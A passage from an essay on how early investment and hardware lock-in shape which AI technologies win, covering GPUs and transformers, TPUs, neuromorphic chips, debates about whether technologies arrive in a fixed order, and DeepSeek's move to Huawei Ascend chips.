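Waiting for four doublings makes the switch about 11 times as expensive, and waiting for ten makes it 67 times as expensive. Switching could still be worthwhile in a large enough market, as Liebowitz and Margolis would point out, but the investor has to stop competitors from copying B once it is cheap. The table also leaves out interest, which matters if recovering the loss takes many years.

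The investor also has to know how quickly B will improve. If B's cost fell by only 20% per doubling, the loss in the middle row would be $916,000 instead of $273,000. The learning rate of a technology that hardly anyone has produced is hard to estimate, so investors may reasonably refuse to fund B even if it would have turned out better.

### Why GPUs favour some neural networks

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not only because it is good. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) argues in *Beyond Moore's Law* that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines run well, as happened when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs, but that it can also delay good ideas that need a different machine.

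GPUs are best at multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers, each used 1,000 times. This reuse saves time because fetching a number from memory takes much longer than multiplying it.

Transformers suit GPUs better than LSTMs do because, during training, a transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, which produces large matrices. An LSTM processes words one at a time, which gives the GPU smaller pieces of work. Spiking neural networks suit GPUs even less well because they rarely reuse a number soon after fetching it.

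*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that the transformer became the standard design because it ran conveniently on GPUs, and that researchers mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs described earlier suggests that convenience was only part of the reason. Gundlach and colleagues measured operations, not hours or dollars, so the LSTM's poor fit with GPUs did not count against it, and the transformer still needed far less computation at scale. But researchers were already using GPUs when they decided which designs to refine, so the hardware could have influenced the result indirectly.

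The history of processors is similarly hard to interpret. In a dataflow machine, each operation runs as soon as its inputs are ready, instead of waiting for its turn in a list of instructions. Yazdanbakhsh suggests that dataflow machines failed commercially partly because existing software suited ordinary processors. But they were also complicated, and ordinary processors were improving so quickly that buyers could get large gains without that complexity. EPIC, a later design, also needed new software, but it performed worse than promised, so lock-in doesn't fully explain its failure.

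### Chips for other calculations

Specialised chips can be much faster than general-purpose ones. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of Anton, a supercomputer for scientific simulation that was 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware when it appeared in 2008. A calculation that runs badly on general-purpose chips may therefore be much cheaper on a machine designed for it. But the same speedup would not cut the cost of a brain emulation 500-fold, because the estimate of $40,000 an hour depends mainly on memory.

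Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks, performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as other chips of the time, according to figures Google published in 2017. Like Nvidia's GPUs, the TPU multiplies large matrices, so it competes with them but favours the same kinds of neural network. A new chip can therefore outperform established ones at the same work, at least if its maker is as rich as Google and can use the chip itself.

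Neuromorphic chips are a bigger departure from GPUs. They imitate neurons and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, so they should suit the networks that GPUs handle badly. Their main attraction is low energy use, but energy is a small part of the cost of computing in a data centre. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 7 cents of the $2 hourly rent. A chip that did the same work without electricity would save only 3.5% of the rent, plus some of the cost of cooling. To be much cheaper, it would also have to do more work for each dollar of its purchase price.

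Low energy use matters more in battery-powered robots, and that market could give neuromorphic chips the early sales they need. Makers of these chips have produced far fewer units than Nvidia has of its GPUs, so a price today would resemble B's $150 in the example. It would show what a small buyer pays now, but not what the chips would cost after many more doublings of output.

### The current paradigm's head start

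In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the current approach to AI has a "first mover advantage" over any competitor that might soon emerge. This was one reason they gave for expecting the current approach to continue when deciding which kind of AI their safety research should prepare for.

GPUs and transformers have an advantage over alternatives partly because of the money already spent on them. The computing used to train leading models is estimated to have grown fourfold a year for 14 years, and the cost of training them 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Skill adds to the advantage, because people who learn today's methods are best placed to improve them. In 2023 alone, people enrolled 6.8 million times in AI-related courses on the teaching site Coursera.

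Shah and colleagues also argue that investors have little reason to fund alternatives while the current approach keeps improving. An unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and its success could make some of developers' existing equipment and skills less valuable. This is close to Arthur's account, except that a few large companies make many of the decisions, rather than many small buyers acting in turn.

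Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs could instead encourage the search for alternatives. If a training run costs $100 million and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, a run five years later will cost about $8 billion. A method that needed a tenth of the computing would save $90 million on the first run and over $7 billion on the later one. They still expect the current approach to attract the vast majority of research investment.

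However, their definition of the current approach is broad enough to cover any system that uses large amounts of computing and data for learning or search, together with better algorithms for doing so. A new kind of network on a neuromorphic chip would still qualify if it learned from large amounts of data. Their examples of real alternatives are emulated people and systems that hardly learn at all. Their argument therefore gives more reason to expect emulation to stay underfunded than to expect transformers and GPUs to keep their lead.

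Having to abandon existing equipment is also less of an obstacle to adopting a new chip than to adopting a new approach to AI. A developer that replaced its GPUs could keep the building, the power supply and much of its data, and it has to replace ageing chips anyway.

Finally, Shah and colleagues argue that no mature alternative looks nearly as promising as the current approach. That is a good reason to expect the current approach to continue for some years, but it doesn't show why the alternatives are behind. They could be worse, or they could be like technology B after four doublings of A.

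### Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physics and economic incentives lead every society to roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They run Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all jobs. If technologies do arrive in much the same order whoever invests, early spending should matter less.

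Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later. They also point out that separate civilisations developed similar things. For example, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and street grids.

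Simultaneous discoveries show that invention can follow quickly once its prerequisites exist, but those prerequisites may depend on earlier investment. The computing that made GPT-4 possible came from decades of spending on chips, some of it by people who wanted better video games. If the same money had gone to a different kind of chip, a different kind of AI might have become possible first.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago (2025) objects that societies don't always use the technologies they could. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but didn't build wheeled carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

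Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it when it was much more expensive than fossil fuels, and it later became competitive. They acted like the patient investor in the example with A and B, and the result suggests that a neglected technology can look permanently expensive until someone pays for its early production. Other neglected technologies might not repay the same support. Climate change also gave governments a reason to buy renewable energy at a loss, and there may be no equally strong reason to buy neuromorphic chips.

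Drago also calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology nobody developed must not have offered a decisive advantage. That is a fair criticism of the broadest version of the position. A claim about cost would be easier to test, such as the claim that a technology never becomes cheaper than an established rival if heavy investment in it comes late. Renewable energy is evidence against that claim.

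The two sides disagree more about automation itself than about competing routes to it. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrict a technology when "readily available substitutes" work about as well for nearly the same price, which is how they explain the decline of nuclear power. Different chips that can run equally good AI are substitutes in this sense. Mechanize could therefore be right that full automation is coming, even if early investment determines for several decades which machines do the work and what they cost.

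### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

China offers a partial test, because US export restrictions have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best GPUs. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that these chips were already serving many customers. Over two hours, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and the rest of each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

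DeepSeek's figures imply revenue of about 117.9 yuan (roughly $17) per chip-hour at its off-peak prices, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. DeepSeek can make money on a chip if owning and running it costs less than that per hour. But this doesn't show whether the chip is cheaper than an Nvidia chip, because the figure is revenue rather than cost and there is no matching figure for Nvidia. It also depends on an unusual workload, in which about 97% of the input was text that the system had already processed and stored, which takes little new computing. Each chip handled about 26,000 new input tokens a second, or 930,000 including the stored ones.

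The move took a lot of engineering. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe six software libraries that DeepSeek had made available for Ascend by the end of September, covering tasks such as multiplying matrices and passing data between chips. They explain the partnership as an exchange in which Huawei gains a leading AI developer to prove its chips' worth and DeepSeek gains computing power it needed but could not buy. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

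In the earlier example, this is like partly removing technology A from the market, so that buyers have to start on technology B. DeepSeek and Huawei are paying the early costs that most buyers would rather leave to others. Once DeepSeek has published the software, other Chinese developers can adopt Ascend more cheaply because they don't have to repeat all the work. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) reports that the improved software reaches 98.5% of the chip's peak speed on one important part of the calculation.

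Nvidia's lead in software can therefore be overcome, at least for running a finished model. Moving training to other chips may be harder. Unnamed analysts cited by CFi.CN expect Chinese developers to use Ascend chips to serve customers and keep their GPUs for training new models.

But DeepSeek has changed suppliers without changing the kind of computing it uses. Ascend chips, like GPUs, have cores for multiplying matrices, and V4.1 Flash is still a large neural network that generates text token by token. Much of the earlier investment in AI, such as research on network designs and training methods, carried over to the new chips. A developer would have to replace much more to move to neuromorphic chips, and nearly everything to move to brain emulation.

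Mechanize could cite Huawei's chip design as an example of convergence, since Huawei had strong reasons to avoid depending on Nvidia and still built a chip for the same kind of calculation. But Arthur's model also predicts this choice, because Huawei's customers already had AI models that needed matrix multiplication, and a very different chip would have had almost nothing to run.
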